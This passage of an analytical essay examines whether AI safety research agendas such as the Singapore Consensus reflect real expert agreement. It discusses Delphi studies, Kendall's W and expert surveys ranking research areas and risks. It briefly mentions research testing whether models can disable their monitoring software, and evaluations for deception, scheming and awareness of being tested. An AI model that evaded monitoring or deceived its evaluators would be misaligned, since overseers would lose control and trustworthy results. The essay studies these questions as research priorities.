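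Neither edition reports a vote, a minimum level of support for an item, or a record of dissent. The organisers also don't explain what happened when comments conflicted. If one participant wanted more on interpretability and another wanted less, the writers or the committee presumably decided.

The organisers' claims nevertheless became stronger. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities" and described the items in their guide for officials as those "experts judge most urgent". They may be right, since more than a hundred people had a chance to object. But they gave no figures, and the guide doesn't rank the items under each policy heading.

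Contributors to both editions took part as individuals, so their employers haven't promised to fund the research or share the results. An official's support for an item, such as research on chip verification, doesn't commit ministers to pay for it either. Agreement among employees of rival organisations is therefore weak evidence of what those organisations will do.

### Three meanings of consensus

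An agenda that simply lists two projects doesn't show which one scientists would fund if they had to choose. For example, a hundred scientists might consider one project to stop models from producing fake nudes and another to verify what AI chips are doing. Perhaps nobody objects to either, and eighty people think both are valuable. If they could fund only one, ninety might choose the project on fake nudes, or they might split evenly.

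| Document | Nobody objected | Most think it valuable | Most rank it above other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue statements | Yes, for the text as a whole | Probably, because each makes few demands | No evidence |
| *Science* paper | Yes, for the text as a whole | Probably, for the nine problems | No evidence for any single problem |
| Singapore Consensus | Nobody objected strongly enough to keep their name off the list | Plausible, but without figures | No evidence |

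The *Science* paper does contain one judgment about relative priority. It recommends spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, well above the existing share, but doesn't divide the money among the nine problems.

The 2026 Singapore edition also has a crude ranking, in which Casper and Mindermann single out misuse, open-weight models and oversight as especially important after the past year's events. Their selection is useful guidance, but it doesn't show how many contributors would have chosen the same three subjects.

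The one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety puts extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them, so a person could sign it while thinking nuclear war is the more urgent danger.

### Agreeing on research while disagreeing about risk

In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues report "a lack of expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control scenarios", one of the edition's main subjects. They quote the International AI Safety Report, which found broad agreement that the systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control. Opinions about the next several years varied greatly. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

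People who disagree this much can still want the same research. A scientist who puts the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in five could both support a test of whether a model can disable the software that monitors it. The sceptic would expect the model to fail, which would be an argument against expensive rules, while the worried scientist would expect it to succeed, which would justify them. Each may think the result will persuade the other.

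A worried scientist and a less worried one can share a research agenda, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend on it. A $10 million test could seem worthwhile to both, but only the worried scientist is likely to want a billion-dollar programme or a pause in development while it runs. A government therefore can't infer from a shared agenda how worried the contributors are. Research also won't settle all of their disagreement, because some of it is about systems nobody has built yet.

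### How to measure agreement

The Delphi method is a well-established way to find out what a group of experts thinks. Organisers ask each expert to anonymously rate a set of items and give reasons. They then show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, and let people revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the ratings stop changing much.

Anonymity matters because people may hesitate to contradict a famous colleague. In Singapore, participants gave some of their comments in person, on a draft from a committee that included Bengio. A Delphi study can still produce artificial agreement if participants move their answers towards the middle only because they have seen where it is, so their reasons and the remaining spread of answers are as important as the average.

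Song and colleagues list the Delphi method among the techniques that researchers should use to assess AI risks, and note that these techniques aren't yet common in the field. They don't report using Delphi on their own agenda.

If every expert ranks the same items, a statistic called Kendall's W expresses their agreement as a number from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for identical rankings:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

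Here m is the number of raters and n the number of items. To find S, add up the ranks each item received, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and add them together. In this invented example, four raters rank three projects, with 1 for the most important:

| Rater | Cyberattack tests | Data filters | Chip verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bo | 1 | 2 | 3 |
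| Chen | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dina | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **5** | **8** | **11** |

The average total is 8, so the totals differ from it by −3, 0 and 3, and S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. W is then (12 × 18) / (16 × 24) = 216/384, or about 0.56. If all four had given Anna's ranking, the totals would have been 4, 8 and 12, and W would have been 1.

With so few raters, a value of 0.56 is weak evidence of moderate agreement, because four people ranking three projects at random would agree at least this much about one time in eight. W can also be low when raters agree within two groups but the groups disagree with each other. If Anna and Bo ranked the projects in one order and Chen and Dina in exactly the reverse order, every total would be 8 and W would be 0. Organisers who publish W should therefore publish the rankings too.

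### A survey that ranked research areas

The closest thing to a ranking of the Singapore subjects is a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note that earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, don't explicitly rank research directions. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 took part. The survey closed in March 2025, before the first Singapore conference.

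Respondents rated areas they knew about on two scales from 1 to 5. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. These came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

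| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
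| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

All five subjects appear in the Singapore editions, which suggests that the organisers included what the specialists surveyed consider most promising. The survey's ranking is much less reliable, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 2, its score would have fallen to 17 and its rank from first to about fourteenth.

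The result for the sixth area, finding hidden abilities in models, is more reliable because sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and their ratings varied little. Research on groups of interacting agents also received good ratings, which supports the greater attention it received in Singapore in 2026.

Other results fit the Singapore agenda less well. Ratings for monitoring and verification built into hardware varied widely, although Casper and Mindermann say that hardware mechanisms matter in all seven of their policy areas. Mathematical proof that AI systems are safe came 54th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. This may be partly because the survey's budget of $10 million over two years favours quick projects.

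The survey can't show how experts would rank work on discrimination against work on cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues dropped all twenty areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because too few people rated them. Most respondents who described their background were computer scientists or machine-learning researchers. The definition of importance would also have disadvantaged research on discrimination, since a biased hiring tool can ruin careers without causing deaths.

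Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This shows how easily experts can agree that good projects exist, but it does not establish which project should come first.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The overall response rate is unknown because some people nominated themselves, but about 20% of the experts whose invitations could be tracked completed the survey (163 of 826).

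The experts rated 24 risks rather than research areas. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, they expected the most severe harm by 2030 from these five:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to rush | 3.49 | 16.6% |
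| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the five are nearly tied on severity. "Catastrophe" includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The probabilities are averages of personal judgments, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

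Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%). If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the most common choice out of their top three, and the researchers describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

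Unlike the Singapore organisers, the researchers published a threshold for agreement. They counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. For most risks, the experts agreed by this standard that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high level of responsibility. The researchers didn't apply the threshold to severity, where opinions about the chance of catastrophe differed sharply, especially for risks without historical precedents. They didn't use Kendall's W for severity either, and it would have suited the data poorly because most experts rated only the risks they knew about.

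The Singapore agenda covers weapons and cyberattacks in detail but says very little about concentration of power. The experts also gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching catastrophic scale even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, but neither Singapore edition covers AI's environmental impact. These gaps don't prove that the organisers chose badly, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which remedies would work, and competition law may do more about concentrated power than any technical project. Stephen Casper and Brian Tse helped produce the 2026 Singapore edition and also co-wrote the study, so the differences between the two may be due as much to the question asked as to who answered it.

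### Would a ranking help?

The organisers have good reasons to be wary of ranking. Their agenda treats the research areas as layers of defence, and a society that funded only the most popular layer would be badly protected. Contributors also can't judge every field equally well, and a useful project might lose its funding because of a low rank, even if the difference between ranks was as small as those in the severity table.

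These are reasons to publish a ranking with the number of raters and the spread of answers. Funders will rank the projects anyway when they decide what to pay for, and they now have to guess what the contributors would advise. The organisers could anonymously poll the contributors on how they would divide an imaginary $100 million among the research areas, and publish the averages for each country and sector. That would show, for example, whether Chinese and American scientists would fund the same work.

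Publishing disagreements would be easier still. In February 2026 an international network of government AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and the European Union, did something similar for AI model testing. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the institutes agreed on principles for reproducibility and transparency and listed questions they still had to discuss, including what information testers should share.
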